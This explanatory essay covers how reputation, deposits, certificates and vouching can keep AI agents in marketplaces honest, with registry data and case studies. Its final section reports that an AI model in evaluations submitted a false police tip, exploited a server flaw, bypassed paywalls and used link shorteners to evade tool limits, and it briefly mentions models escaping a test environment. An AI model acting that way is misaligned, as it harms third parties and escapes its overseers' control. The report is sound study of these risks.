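In the researchers' standard example, an agent earns a fee of 6% of its volume and can steal 70% of that volume by cheating. Re-entry costs 0.05, and a new identity attracts a volume of only 0.01. Suppose there is no deposit, reputations change too slowly to matter, and next period's income is worth 90% of this period's. The present and future fees on each unit of volume are then worth 0.06 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.6, but the agent can steal 0.7, so each extra unit adds 0.1 to the net gain from cheating. The net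 cost of starting again is about 0.045 whatever the agent's size, so it deters a small agent but not a large one. Cheating pays once the volume exceeds about 0.45, which an agent with a level of 0.9 reaches at a maturity of only 0.22.

For a more patient operator, who values next period's income at 95% of this period's, the fees on each unit are worth 1.2. A better reputation then strengthens the reason to be honest, and cheating is unprofitable at any volume. Gatta and colleagues prove the general rule that, when reputations change slowly and there are no deposits, temptation grows with reputation if the share a cheat can take exceeds the fee divided by (1 − δ). A shop therefore shouldn't keep raising an agent's limits just because the agent's record keeps improving.

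They also prove that a better or more mature reputation never reduces what the agent can expect to earn. They find that making a cheat start again deters it more than letting it continue under a damaged name, as long as the damaged name is still worth more than a new one. This comparison holds the future value of each record fixed, but their full numerical solutions generally agree with it. In practice, a cheat may be able to choose whichever option leaves it better off.

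In the numerical solutions, the simple rule was almost exact when each period's news had a weight of 0.1% in the agent's record. The rule became less accurate as the weight rose to 20%, and temptation could rise with reputation in one part of the range and fall in another. Larger deposits and greater patience generally reduced the share of reputations at which cheating was profitable. In one series with slow updates, raising the deposit in steps to 30% of volume eventually eliminated cheating. The model uses illustrative numbers, and nobody has yet fitted it to a real market.

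### What a deposit costs honest agents

If tying up the money costs 3% of the deposit per period, a deposit of about 8% of volume would keep even the largest agent honest in the example with 90%. The deposit would use up about 4% of that agent's fee income.

A larger deposit would also give the agent less reason to do good work. Better work attracts more business later, but more business requires a larger deposit, so the agent earns less on each extra unit. Gatta and colleagues prove that among agents that always stay honest, a larger deposit never increases effort and may reduce it. They therefore recommend the smallest deposit that prevents cheating. Effort tends to fall as the reputation level rises, since an agent with excellent ratings has little to gain from better ones. Effort tends to rise with maturity, because a good rating attracts more business when a long record supports it.

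A deposit can even make cheating more tempting, because a cheat loses it once while an honest agent pays for tying it up in every period. If that costs 3% per period and next period's income is worth 97.5% of this period's, the total cost is 0.03 / 0.025 = 1.2 for each 1 deposited, which is more than the deposit itself. For an agent with enough business, a larger deposit then reduces the advantage of honesty, though under the model's assumptions never by enough to turn an honest agent into a cheat. Paying interest on deposits would reduce the problem.

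### An open registry with almost free identities

The Ethereum blockchain provides a practical test of identities that are easy to create. In August 2025, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard for three public registries of AI agents. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a description of its services. The reputation registry holds ratings from clients. The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by someone who repeats the job and loses a deposit if the check is dishonest. Anyone can register an agent without permission, and the version now in use lets owners transfer identities to one another.

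The identity and reputation registries opened on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on all three blockchains until 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid description and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
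| Median cost of giving a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Share of reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of rated agents with no ratings left after removing theirs | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The researchers flagged reviewers whose accounts got their first money from the same source. This doesn't prove the accounts had one owner, because unrelated people may use the same exchange. But the largest groups also moved from agent to agent, giving similar scores with the same labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

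The contracts stop owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening another account. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. A single top rating was enough to raise the median agent's average above 90 out of 100.

Ruining an honest agent's score is just as cheap. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. The contracts accept almost any number as a rating, so one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. At the time of the study, the median agent on Base whose income the researchers could identify had received only 70 cents, but that was still 259 times the cost of moving its score.

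A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, warns that fake identities can inflate reputations and leaves it to others to build systems that judge the reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found no such systems in place, and nobody had opened the validation registry on any of the three blockchains.

### One owner with many identities

In a Sybil attack, one owner runs many identities that pose as independent parties. The owner can use them to praise each other or attack a rival, and can keep some in reserve in case it needs a clean name. More than 550,000 agent identities existed in blockchain-based markets by October 2026, so the number of identities that support an agent is poor evidence of how many people trust it.

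One response is to charge for each identity. In the online discussion of *ERC-8004*, a commenter proposes a deposit for every agent, so that 10,000 fake agents would need 10,000 deposits. If the deposits are refundable, an owner placing 10,000 deposits of $28.30 needs $283,000 up front but loses only about $1,180 in interest by tying the money up for a month at 5% a year. The deposits deter much more if owners forfeit them for fake praise, but then somebody has to detect the praise and prove that it is fake.

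Xiong and colleagues recommend counting a rating only if a payment or a completed task supports it. An owner can still pay itself and lose only the transaction fee and any commission. Xiong and colleagues also suggest using the median rating instead of the mean and limiting the total influence of reviewers with the same source of funds. The median protects an agent with 1,000 honest ratings, because an attacker would need about as many fake ones to control it, but it does little to protect an agent with only two honest ratings.

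A different approach limits how much fake identities can take, however trustworthy they look. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) sets a monetary limit on the trust that one agent extends to another. A payment goes through only if a chain of agents connects the buyer to the seller, with enough unused trust at every link. The system reserves trust equal to the payment along the chain, then releases it if the buyer is satisfied or deletes it if the buyer complains.

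Suppose honest agents have extended a total of 20 units of trust to a cheat's identities. The cheat can create 10,000 more identities that trust one another without limit, but any payment from an honest agent still has to use part of the same 20 units. Honest agents therefore can't have more than 20 units at risk unless they extend more trust. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, the amount at risk stayed within the limit. Approving a common payment cost between $0.04 and $0.21.

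The method needs some agents that everyone accepts as honest from the start. A newcomer that wants to sell services can pay a fee to get its first link from one of them, so this protection also has an entry fee.

### Who each measure keeps out

| Measure | What a cheat loses | Honest operators it may keep out |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | The money | Those without spare cash |
| Verified legal owner | The chance to start again, and possibly a lawsuit | Those without accepted documents or with good reason to stay anonymous |
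| Slow build-up of privileges | Time and income | Those that can't survive months of low income |
| Insurance | Affordable cover, if the insurer recognises the cheat | Those that insurers consider too risky or too small |

An entry fee high enough to deter wealthy players from cheating can keep poor ones out. Friedman and Resnick consider a case where some players value money at only a hundredth of what others do. In their example, a tenth of the players leave each period, and the gain from cheating is 1. Deterring a wealthy player would take a fee of about 111, but a poor player can expect to earn at most about 10 and would stay away. The problem is smaller when the gain from cheating is money, because forfeiting $50 cancels a $50 theft for rich and poor alike. But a small operator must still find the $50 in advance. In the earlier example, a deposit of 28.3 equals 14 periods of a newcomer's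 income.

Unlike a plain entry fee, a deposit also requires somebody to decide when the agent has misbehaved. If that judge wrongly confiscates a deposit of 28.3 in 1% of periods, an honest agent loses 0.28 per period on average. An established agent can absorb this loss, but it is 14% of a newcomer's income.

Verifying an agent's legal owner ties its record to the company or person behind it, so a new name doesn't erase the record, and the operator doesn't have to lock up money. The check has to identify the people who control the company, because a cheat may be able to set up another one. Friedman and Resnick propose a version that protects privacy, in which an intermediary gives each person only one identifier for a particular marketplace or community. With cryptography similar to that behind anonymous credentials, even the intermediary can't tell which identifier belongs to whom. A person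 could still borrow somebody else's documents to get a second identifier.

Granting privileges gradually requires neither cash nor documents. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes giving agents access to more data and tools as their records improve. Newcomers might start with isolated test tasks or put up a larger deposit. The proposal keeps a separate record for each kind of work, so 500 successful debugging jobs would not qualify an agent for a security audit. Otherwise, an agent could build a good record on easy jobs, then use it to get a valuable one and cheat. Chishti and colleagues have not tested the design and leave open the best balance for newcomers.

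The honesty condition suggests how fast privileges can grow. A brand-new agent that cheats and starts again has only delayed its rise by one period. If the rise takes twelve periods, this costs it 8 × 0.95¹² = 4.3. The same calculation for later periods gives the largest theft that the record alone can deter:

| Honest periods completed | Largest theft deterred |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 18.7 |
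| 6 | 35.5 |
| 9 | 55.0 |
| 12 | 69.9 |

A shop that kept an agent's opportunities for theft below these amounts could do without a deposit. But honest newcomers would lose 73.5 in today's money, because they would earn 2 instead of 10 for twelve periods. Friedman and Resnick find slow starts less efficient than dues for a similar reason. Dues move value from newcomers to established players, whereas a slow start prevents worthwhile business.

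Letting newcomers choose between a deposit and a longer period of restricted access would exclude fewer of them. A shop that has to deter a theft of 50 could offer three periods of restricted access with a deposit of 28.3, or eight periods without one. The first option costs an honest newcomer 22.8 in lost income, or 51.1 in total if the deposit earns no interest and is never returned. The second costs 53.9. Operators with cash would probably take the first, and those without it could still join through the second.

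Insurance replaces a large deposit with a regular premium. If an agent causes a loss of 50, the insurer compensates the shop. But an insured operator has less reason to be careful. Friedman and Resnick mention this problem, known as moral hazard, as a drawback of insurance on auction sites. So the operator may have to bear part of each loss or pay a higher premium after a claim. Insurance also doesn't prevent whitewashing if a cheat can buy a new policy under another name, so the insurer has to know the legal owner.

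Insurers face the same difficulty with newcomers as shops do. If they expect 2% of new agents to cause a loss of 50 in any period, the premium must be at least 1, half a newcomer's income. If they expect 6%, it must be at least 3, more than a newcomer earns.

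## Certificates and vouching

A newcomer could stop being judged by the group average sooner if somebody trustworthy examined it first. A certificate is a statement by an examiner, the certifier, that an agent met a certain standard. Vouching is a less formal recommendation from somebody counterparties already trust. Neither helps a counterparty if bad agents can get it as easily as good ones.

### When only good agents apply

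An agent gains from applying for a certificate if its chance of passing, multiplied by what access is worth to it, exceeds the fee. Good agents apply and bad ones stay away when

An application fee for a certificate can separate good agents from bad ones if it is set between two amounts. It must be less than a good agent's chance of passing multiplied by what access is worth to that agent, and more than the same product for a bad agent. Applying is then worth the fee, on average, only for good agents.

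Suppose access is worth 100 to a good agent and 150 to a bad one, since theft can pay better than honest work. The fee is 40, and good agents pass 95% of the time, so a good agent gains 95 − 40 = 55 on average.

| Bad agent's chance of passing | Its gain from applying | Who applies | Fees that would keep only bad agents away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −10 | Only good agents | 30 to 95 |
| 50% | 35 | Both | 75 to 95 |
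| 80% | 80 | Both | None |

A certifier with a fairly weak test can still separate good agents from bad ones by charging more. If bad agents pass 50% of the time, a fee of 80 deters them but leaves a good agent a gain of only 15. If they pass more than 63% of the time, any fee high enough to deter them also deters good agents, so only a better test can separate the two.

The certifier also has to charge applicants who fail. If it charged only those who passed, a bad agent with a 20% chance of passing would gain 0.2 × (150 − 40) = 22 on average and would apply. If every attempt is charged, a bad agent that retakes the test until it passes loses money on average, because it needs five attempts at 40 each and pays 200 for access worth 150. It might do better if it learned something about the test from each failure.

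A certificate can be useful even when both good and bad agents apply for it. Suppose 6% of actions come from bad agents, who always do harm, and the rest come from good agents, who never do. If bad agents pass the test half the time, 3.3% of certified agents' actions are harmful, which is within the shop's limit of 4.76%. If they pass 80% of the time, the share is 5.1%, and the shop should refuse certified agents too. Once bad agents pass more than about 74% of the time, shops that understand the test ignore the certificate, so it is no longer worth the fee to any agent.

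These figures assume that all the good agents apply. A well-known operator that already has access may not bother. If only 30% of good agents apply, while all the bad ones apply and half of them pass, 10.1% of certified agents' actions are harmful, compared with 4.3% of uncertified agents' actions. The shop would then do best to accept the uncertified agents and refuse the certified ones, even though a good agent that applies is almost twice as likely to pass as a bad one.

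### Giving certified agents a right of access

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes a system in which a site may not refuse a certified agent merely because it is automated, though it may still refuse uncertified ones. The paper argues that companies invest too little in adapting their agents to a particular site because they lose that work if the site later blocks them. If users had an unconditional right to bring an agent, companies would invest more, but they would neglect risks to the site and to other people.

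In the model, companies differ in how much it costs them to make an agent capable and compliant. If the net gain from certification is always larger for companies with lower costs, those with costs below a cutoff apply and the rest don't. Zhang and Xu assume that lower-cost companies gain more instead of deriving it, and the assumption doesn't account for companies' intentions. A skilled criminal may be able to meet the requirements at low cost and have more to gain from access than an honest operator. The result therefore gives more reason to expect certification to keep out careless operators than criminal ones.

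A company that would otherwise have chosen a lower standard does only the minimum needed to pass. A certificate therefore shows that an agent met the standard, but gives no reason to think the agent exceeded it. If a certifier's measurements contain errors and the certifier wants to be very sure before approving an agent, the standard becomes stricter in practice and more good agents fail. Zhang and Xu want certifiers to suspend bad agents that were wrongly approved and to let good agents appeal.

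Zhang and Xu warn that certification becomes an entry barrier if the standard is needlessly costly, opaque or discriminatory, or if the platform controls it without review. In the example, an honest operator that values access at 30 will not pay a fee of 40. A platform with its own assistant could keep out many more such operators by adding requirements in the name of safety. But the platform also knows the most about its own systems and the abuse they attract. Zhang and Xu would accept platform review for low-risk uses but lean towards independent auditors under public oversight where the platform competes with the agents it judges. Their simulations use illustrative numbers, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

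### A privacy seal on the wrong websites

In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy practices. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared TRUSTe's members with other popular websites, about half a million in all. Edelman measured trustworthiness using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated systems gave each site a new email address and counted the junk mail it received. They also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned them for spyware.

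| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained after Edelman controlled for traffic and type of site. It also held among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

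TRUSTe's entry test was weak. It relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments, and TRUSTe earned up to $7,999 a year from each member but nothing from an applicant it rejected. A bad site passed almost as easily as a good one, so no fee could have met the separation condition by keeping out only the bad sites. TRUSTe also rarely expelled anyone. It revoked two certificates in ten years and concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 required a member to change anything.

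BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau, examined applicants more closely and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its members did better, but with only three bad sites among 287, the difference was not statistically significant. Close examination was also slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 of these certificates, and later closed the programme to new applicants.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings when an earlier version of the study appeared, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful one had to make changes first. The 12% failure rate doesn't show that certification separates good sites from bad, because a test could reject 12% of each. A better objection is that TRUSTe's rules did not restrict software downloads or the volume of email, so SiteAdvisor was partly measuring things TRUSTe had never promised. Edelman, who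 sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answers that ordinary users took the seal as a general sign of good practice. A shop could make the same mistake by treating a data protection certificate as evidence that an agent orders the right shoes.

TRUSTe's membership appears to have worsened over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later measure, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. (The 5.4% figure covers only members among the most popular sites.) Edelman suggests that users learn slowly, so bad sites can profit for years from the reputation of a certifier's first members.

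Companies also kept their certificates without being rechecked. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2015), TRUSTe failed more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013 to carry out the annual recertification it had promised. TRUSTe settled the case, and the final order bars it from misrepresenting how it certifies companies.

### An industry that did not expel anyone

After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the public's opinion of the whole chemical industry fell. Most people did not distinguish one company from another. In 1989, the industry's main US trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of more than 100 management practices that all its members had to adopt.

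King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme worked. They followed 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that facilities must report to the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

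Members of the programme polluted more than comparable non-members. They also cut their relative emissions more slowly, although this difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. After 1990, non-members increased their annual rate of cuts in absolute emissions by about 11 percentage points, compared with less than 2 for members.

The study is better evidence that Responsible Care failed to improve its members than that it attracted polluters. Most members already belonged to the trade association when the programme began, so they had not joined to benefit from the programme's reputation. Firms that joined later polluted more than those that stayed out, but so did firms that left. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms were rushing to join or that clean ones were leaving. Members may also have reported their emissions more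 fully than non-members, which would make them look dirtier.

King and Lenox blame the lack of penalties. Firms set their own targets, assessed their own progress and sent the results to the association. The association required no outside check and had expelled no firm for failing to comply. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The programme in the US nuclear industry, where a government regulator could inspect a plant and order it to shut down, had more success.

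The chemical industry later added outside verification and a system for disciplining members. In the Tuck School of Business article *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King reports signs that these changes helped, as members had become more likely to run environmental systems that were reducing toxic waste. King's own research had prompted the reform, and the article doesn't separate the effect of outside verification from that of discipline.

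### Certificates for software that changes

An AI agent may change much more than a chemical plant does in the year after an inspection. Suppose a certificate lasts a year and the operator updates the model every two months. The tested version is then in use for only a sixth of that year. If each update has a 5% chance of introducing a fault that would have made the agent fail the test, there is a 23% chance that at least one of the five updates before the certificate expires does so.

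To account for updates, a certificate can name the version tested and lapse when the operator changes the agent. But six full tests a year at 40 each would cost 240, far more than the 100 that access is worth to a good operator. The certifier would need a cheap automatic test for routine updates and could keep the full test for larger changes. Zhang and Xu propose reviewing the standard itself regularly, and also after a serious failure or the discovery of a new weakness.

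Some existing schemes examine the company instead of the agent. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. Certificates for it can remain valid through model updates because they cover procedures. But as with Responsible Care's codes, a company can follow the procedures and still get poor results. Cloudflare's list of signed agents also works somewhat like a certificate, but its conditions for joining don't include a test of how often an agent gets an order wrong.

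Zhang and Xu's requirements are closer to what a shop needs to know. An agent would have to show that it

- acts only with the user's explicit permission, and stops when the user withdraws it
- collects only the data it needs for the task
- respects limits on how fast it sends requests
- keeps reliable logs of what it did and who approved it
- has a procedure for reporting and stopping security failures.

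They also want separate certificates for separate tasks, so that an agent approved to compare products isn't automatically approved to pay for them. These requirements would make mistakes easier to trace, but a shop would still want a measured error rate. Before relying on any certificate, it should ask which version the certifier tested, which harms the test covered, what share of applicants failed and how many certificates the certifier has revoked.

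### Groups that police themselves

A certifier that earns fees from its members has a short-term reason to keep them, while a group whose members share a reputation has a reason to remove those who damage it. Lenox (2004) notes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the cost of failing to self-regulate often falls on the whole industry.

Tirole analyses a variant of the model of collective reputation in which customers see only the average quality of a firm's work. The firm sometimes discovers which workers are careless and dismisses them. An association of agent operators could do the same with its members, or a single operator with its many users, when shops can't tell them apart.

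Suppose the group has the earlier mix of 58% honest members, 2% cheats and 40% opportunists, with the same turnover and chance of discovery. Suppose also that being careful costs a member 1 a month, that customers would pay 1.30 a month for careful service and nothing for careless service, and that members share the income equally.

| | Opportunists are careful | Opportunists are careless |
|---|---|---|
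| Careless members, without expulsion | 2% | 42% |
| Careless members, with expulsion | 0.4% | 11.6% |
| Monthly income per member, with expulsion | 1.30 | 1.15 |
| Value to an opportunist of being careful | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Value to an opportunist of being careless | 2.3 | 2.1 |

Expulsion removes most of the cheats in both cases, but opportunists take care only if membership is worth keeping. At an income of 1.30, they prefer to take care and stay, but at 1.15 they prefer to skip it and risk expulsion, which keeps the group's income low. Both the high-income and low-income states can therefore sustain themselves, much as in Tirole's model without expulsion.

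A group that has been lax for a while may be unable to recover by expelling only the members it catches. Tirole concludes from his model that its only chance may be to dismiss everybody, including the honest members, and start again. An operator could do this by closing all its accounts and readmitting users after a new check. He also assumes that nobody expelled from one group joins another, which would be hard to ensure if expelled agents could return under new names.

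### When free-riders raise quality

Expelling weak members can also backfire. *Collective Quality* (Fleckinger, Mimra and Zago, 2024) studies producers who share a name, such as the growers of Champagne. Each producer has a private cost, between 0 and 1, of making a good product. Customers value a good product at 1 and a bad one at 0. Experts identify a good product with probability e. Identified products sell for 1, and the rest sell for μ, the probability that an unidentified product from that group is good.

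Making a good product raises a producer's expected income by e(1 − μ), so a producer will make one if its cost is lower. The better the reputation μ, the less a producer gains from quality. A producer known individually to have low costs therefore can't be relied on to make only good products, because customers who expected perfection would pay 1 even for unidentified products. In a group, free-riders hold down the price of unidentified products, which gives efficient producers a stronger reason to earn recognition.

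Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and experts identify two-thirds of good products.

| | Known individually | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of products that are good | 45% | 50% |
| Value to customers minus costs, per producer | 0.33 | 0.375 |
| Income of a producer whose costs are zero | 1 | 0.75 |

The group makes more good products, and the producers with the lowest costs make all of them. But the best producer earns more alone, as the last row shows, and so leaves. The next best then does the same, until everyone trades under their own name. Fleckinger and colleagues prove that any group producing some quality breaks up in this way unless members make payments to one another.

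In one of their solutions, every member pays a fee of 1 to join and receives a bonus of 1/e, or 1.5, when experts recognise its product as good. If everyone makes good products, two-thirds of members get the bonus and the fees exactly cover it. Every producer then finds it worthwhile to make good products. An association of agent operators could copy this by rewarding operators from membership fees when their work passes an outside audit, although members would then have a reason to fake the results. In the other solution, the group sells everything itself and pays members only for recognised products. Members pay nothing in advance, but the group could cheat them by denying that experts had recognised their work.

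In the model, a lenient entry test can also lower overall quality. If the group in the example admitted the best 80% of producers, the share of all products that are good would fall from 50% to 46%. The members would have a better reputation but less reason to maintain it, and the producers left out would make nothing good. A very strict threshold, however, can raise total value a little.

Which of the two theories fits agents better depends on what counterparties learn about them. In Tirole's model they learn only of bad conduct, while in Fleckinger and colleagues' model they learn only of good work. Shops and banks mostly hear about agents when something goes wrong, so Tirole's case for expulsion probably suits them better. Software projects are closer to a mix of the two models, because maintainers inspect each contribution and can recognise good work as well as bad.

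### Open-source projects under pressure

Open-source projects long relied on a separation condition without having to design one, because writing a plausible bug report or code change took hours, and that work acted as an application fee. AI has removed most of the work. If the fee drops from 40 to 2, the bad agent that passes 20% of the time gains 28 on average by applying, instead of losing 10.

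curl, a widely used program for transferring data, paid rewards for reports of security flaws. Poor reports written with AI overwhelmed its small team. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, first asked people to declare whether they had used AI. That worked for three or four reports, after which people stopped admitting it. Banning people who used AI failed too, since they could open a new account the next day, and public shaming reduced the problem without ending it. The project closed the reward scheme at the end of January 2026 and moved reports to GitHub, a site where developers share code, without payment, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

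The reward attracted such reports because they could be profitable even if few were right. Suppose a valid report earned $1,000 and one careless AI report in 100 was right. Each careless report would then earn its sender $10 on average, far more than it costs to generate. Ending the payments removes that profit, but people who want curl to be secure still have a reason to report flaws.

Because some people used AI carelessly, those who used it carefully or not at all also lost the chance of a reward. According to a news report Tsai quotes in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. A refundable deposit might have spared good reporters this loss. With the same numbers, a $20 deposit, forfeited for worthless reports, would turn the careless sender's $10 gain into a loss of about $10. The team would still have had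 to read every report to decide who got the money back.

### Vouching for contributors

Another response is to accept work only from people whom somebody trusts. On 7 February, Willison (2026) reported the launch of Vouch, a system by the developer Mitchell Hashimoto. In a project that uses Vouch, people can't contribute until an authorized person has vouched for them. The project can also "denounce" bad contributors, which effectively blocks them. According to the system's description on Ecosyste.ms, the small effort of submitting a change is no longer enough to establish trust. Each project decides who deserves a vouch and what follows from one.

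Vouching lets projects expel contributors, a power Responsible Care did not use. It also attaches trust to a person instead of a model version, so a vouched contributor who switches to a worse agent is still answerable for what it submits. But a maintainer who vouches carelessly loses little under the basic system. The project could change that by withdrawing the right to vouch from anyone whose recommendations repeatedly turn out badly.

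Requiring contributors to be vouched for makes it harder for honest strangers to take part. A student with a good first contribution may know nobody in the project. One solution is to let strangers introduce themselves and submit one small change, which maintainers review before deciding whether to vouch. This works only while maintainers have time to review applicants, and poor AI submissions use up that time.

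There is still little evidence on how well Vouch works. rosslazer's *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files* reports that Ghostty uses it to filter out worthless AI contributions, but this doesn't show that quality improved. A project could measure Vouch's effect by comparing the share of contributions it merges and the number of first-time contributors it gains before and after adopting it.

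Projects can also share their lists. Vouch stores them as plain text, so one project can check whether another already trusts a newcomer, according to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*. This helps honest contributors who would otherwise start from nothing at each project. rosslazer built an index that collects the lists from across GitHub and gives each person a score. Vouches from popular projects count for more, which limits the effect of fake ones. The next planned step is to let projects use the score to approve contributors automatically.

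Automatic approval would spread mistakes along with trust. Suppose 50 projects accept anyone whom any one of them has vouched for, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly vouching for a particular bad contributor. If the projects judge independently, there is a 39% chance that at least one makes the mistake and so admits that person to all 50. Requiring vouches from two projects cuts that chance to 9%. This protection disappears if the second project vouches only because the first one did, so a shared list should record which vouches are based on the project's own review of the contributor's work.

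## Responding when another agent's misconduct becomes public

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller AI models, invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved killings. The model filled in its tip form and indicated that it might have information about one of the murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They found the tip in the site's records, labelled as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it.

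The police still objected, saying that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and that technology companies must stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. They also complained that Anthropic hadn't informed them for months (Landymore, 2026, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*).

Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published a wider account. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude had

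- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
- worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and judged the real-world impact minimal. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

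Anthropic also cut live web access for its internal evaluations and said it was changing how it trains its models, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. It conceded that its alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as intended, was not yet sufficient for skills such as searching the web and operating a computer, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*. A shopping agent needs both skills.

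### Did trust in other companies' agents fall?

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of whether shops treated orders from agents differently after Anthropic's report. JPMorgan's chief executive spoke of "rogue agents" four days after the report but named no incident, and Amazon had blocked Muse 19 days before it. In July, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) grouped OpenAI and Anthropic together, treating their disclosures as raising the same questions about how AI companies secure their tests, but press coverage is poor evidence of how shops treated agents.

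Comparing refusals before and after 9 October would also lack an uneventful baseline. According to Android Authority, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped an isolated test environment. Anthropic reported on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations' systems, and added a fourth case on 9 September. Any fall in trust in October could have begun with one of these disclosures.

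A shop can still estimate how much the Philadelphia tip should count against the agents that visit it. The tip came from a test in which the model had to make up its own tasks, which no customer asks a shopping agent to do. But submitting a form that should not have been sent is close to placing an order that nobody approved. The tip is therefore some evidence about agents that run on the same model and submit forms unsupervised, but much weaker evidence about an agent that asks its user before submitting anything.

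### What happened to innocent firms after product scandals

Economists have measured spillover after scandals over ordinary products, where they can compare sales before and after.

| Scandal | Comparison | Loss to firms not at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated Chinese milk, 2008 | Firms' export revenue before and after, relative to the industry's national trend | 64% of the effect on contaminated firms |
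| Volkswagen's emissions fraud, 2015 | Other German carmakers before and after, relative to carmakers from elsewhere | 34.6% of annual sales |
| Recalls of unsafe toys, 2007 | Christmas sales of infant and preschool toys in 2007 and 2005 | About 25% of sales |

In the dairy scandal, producers sold milk containing melamine, an industrial chemical that makes watered-down milk look higher in protein. Bai, Gazze and Wang (2019), in *Collective Reputation in Trade*, used export records and official inspection reports to separate contaminated firms from the rest. The contaminated firms' export revenue fell by 84%. If the 64% figure for uncontaminated firms is a share of that 84% drop, their revenue fell by about 54%.

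Firms that government inspectors had cleared did no better than firms that nobody had inspected, perhaps because foreign buyers no longer trusted the inspectors. Spillover was smaller in countries where people knew more about who was involved, and new exporters suffered more than established ones. Both results fit the Beta calculation, in which bad news lowers the estimate more when the record is short. The findings suggest that a scandal will hurt a new operator more than an established one, and that a certificate from a distrusted certifier won't do much to repair the damage.

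Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) estimated how buyers weigh a car's price against its other qualities, and used this to put a dollar value on the trust that other German carmakers lost. After the scandal, buyers valued a car from one of these makers at $2,057 less on average. Some of that distrust may have been justified, since Daimler, the maker of Mercedes-Benz, agreed in 2020 to pay about $1.5 billion to settle US claims that it had also cheated on emissions tests for its diesel vehicles.

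The toy recalls are the closest parallel to a fault in a shared AI model. Most of them were for lead paint on toys made in China, where most of the industry made its toys. *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2009) uses monthly sales from January 2005 to December 2007. It finds that when a manufacturer recalled one type of toy, its sales of that type were about 30% lower than would otherwise be expected. Makers without recalls saw their sales fall by 25%. If the 30% drop came on top of that fall, sales of the recalled types fell by about 47%, and makers without recalls lost roughly half as much.

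The 25% figure is less secure than the 30%, because it has no unaffected group of toys as a control. Fashions in toys change every year, and a weak economy could also have reduced spending. Freedman and colleagues respond to the point about the economy by noting that book sales were flat in 2007 and video game sales rose by about 43%. They also cite an October 2007 survey in which 33% of American adults said they would buy fewer toys that season because of the recalls.

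In both the dairy and the toy case, innocent firms lost at least half as much as the culprits. In the experiments by Manoli and colleagues, people passed on a similar share of their distrust from one AI to others. This may be a coincidence, but it suggests that large spillovers are not limited to questionnaires.

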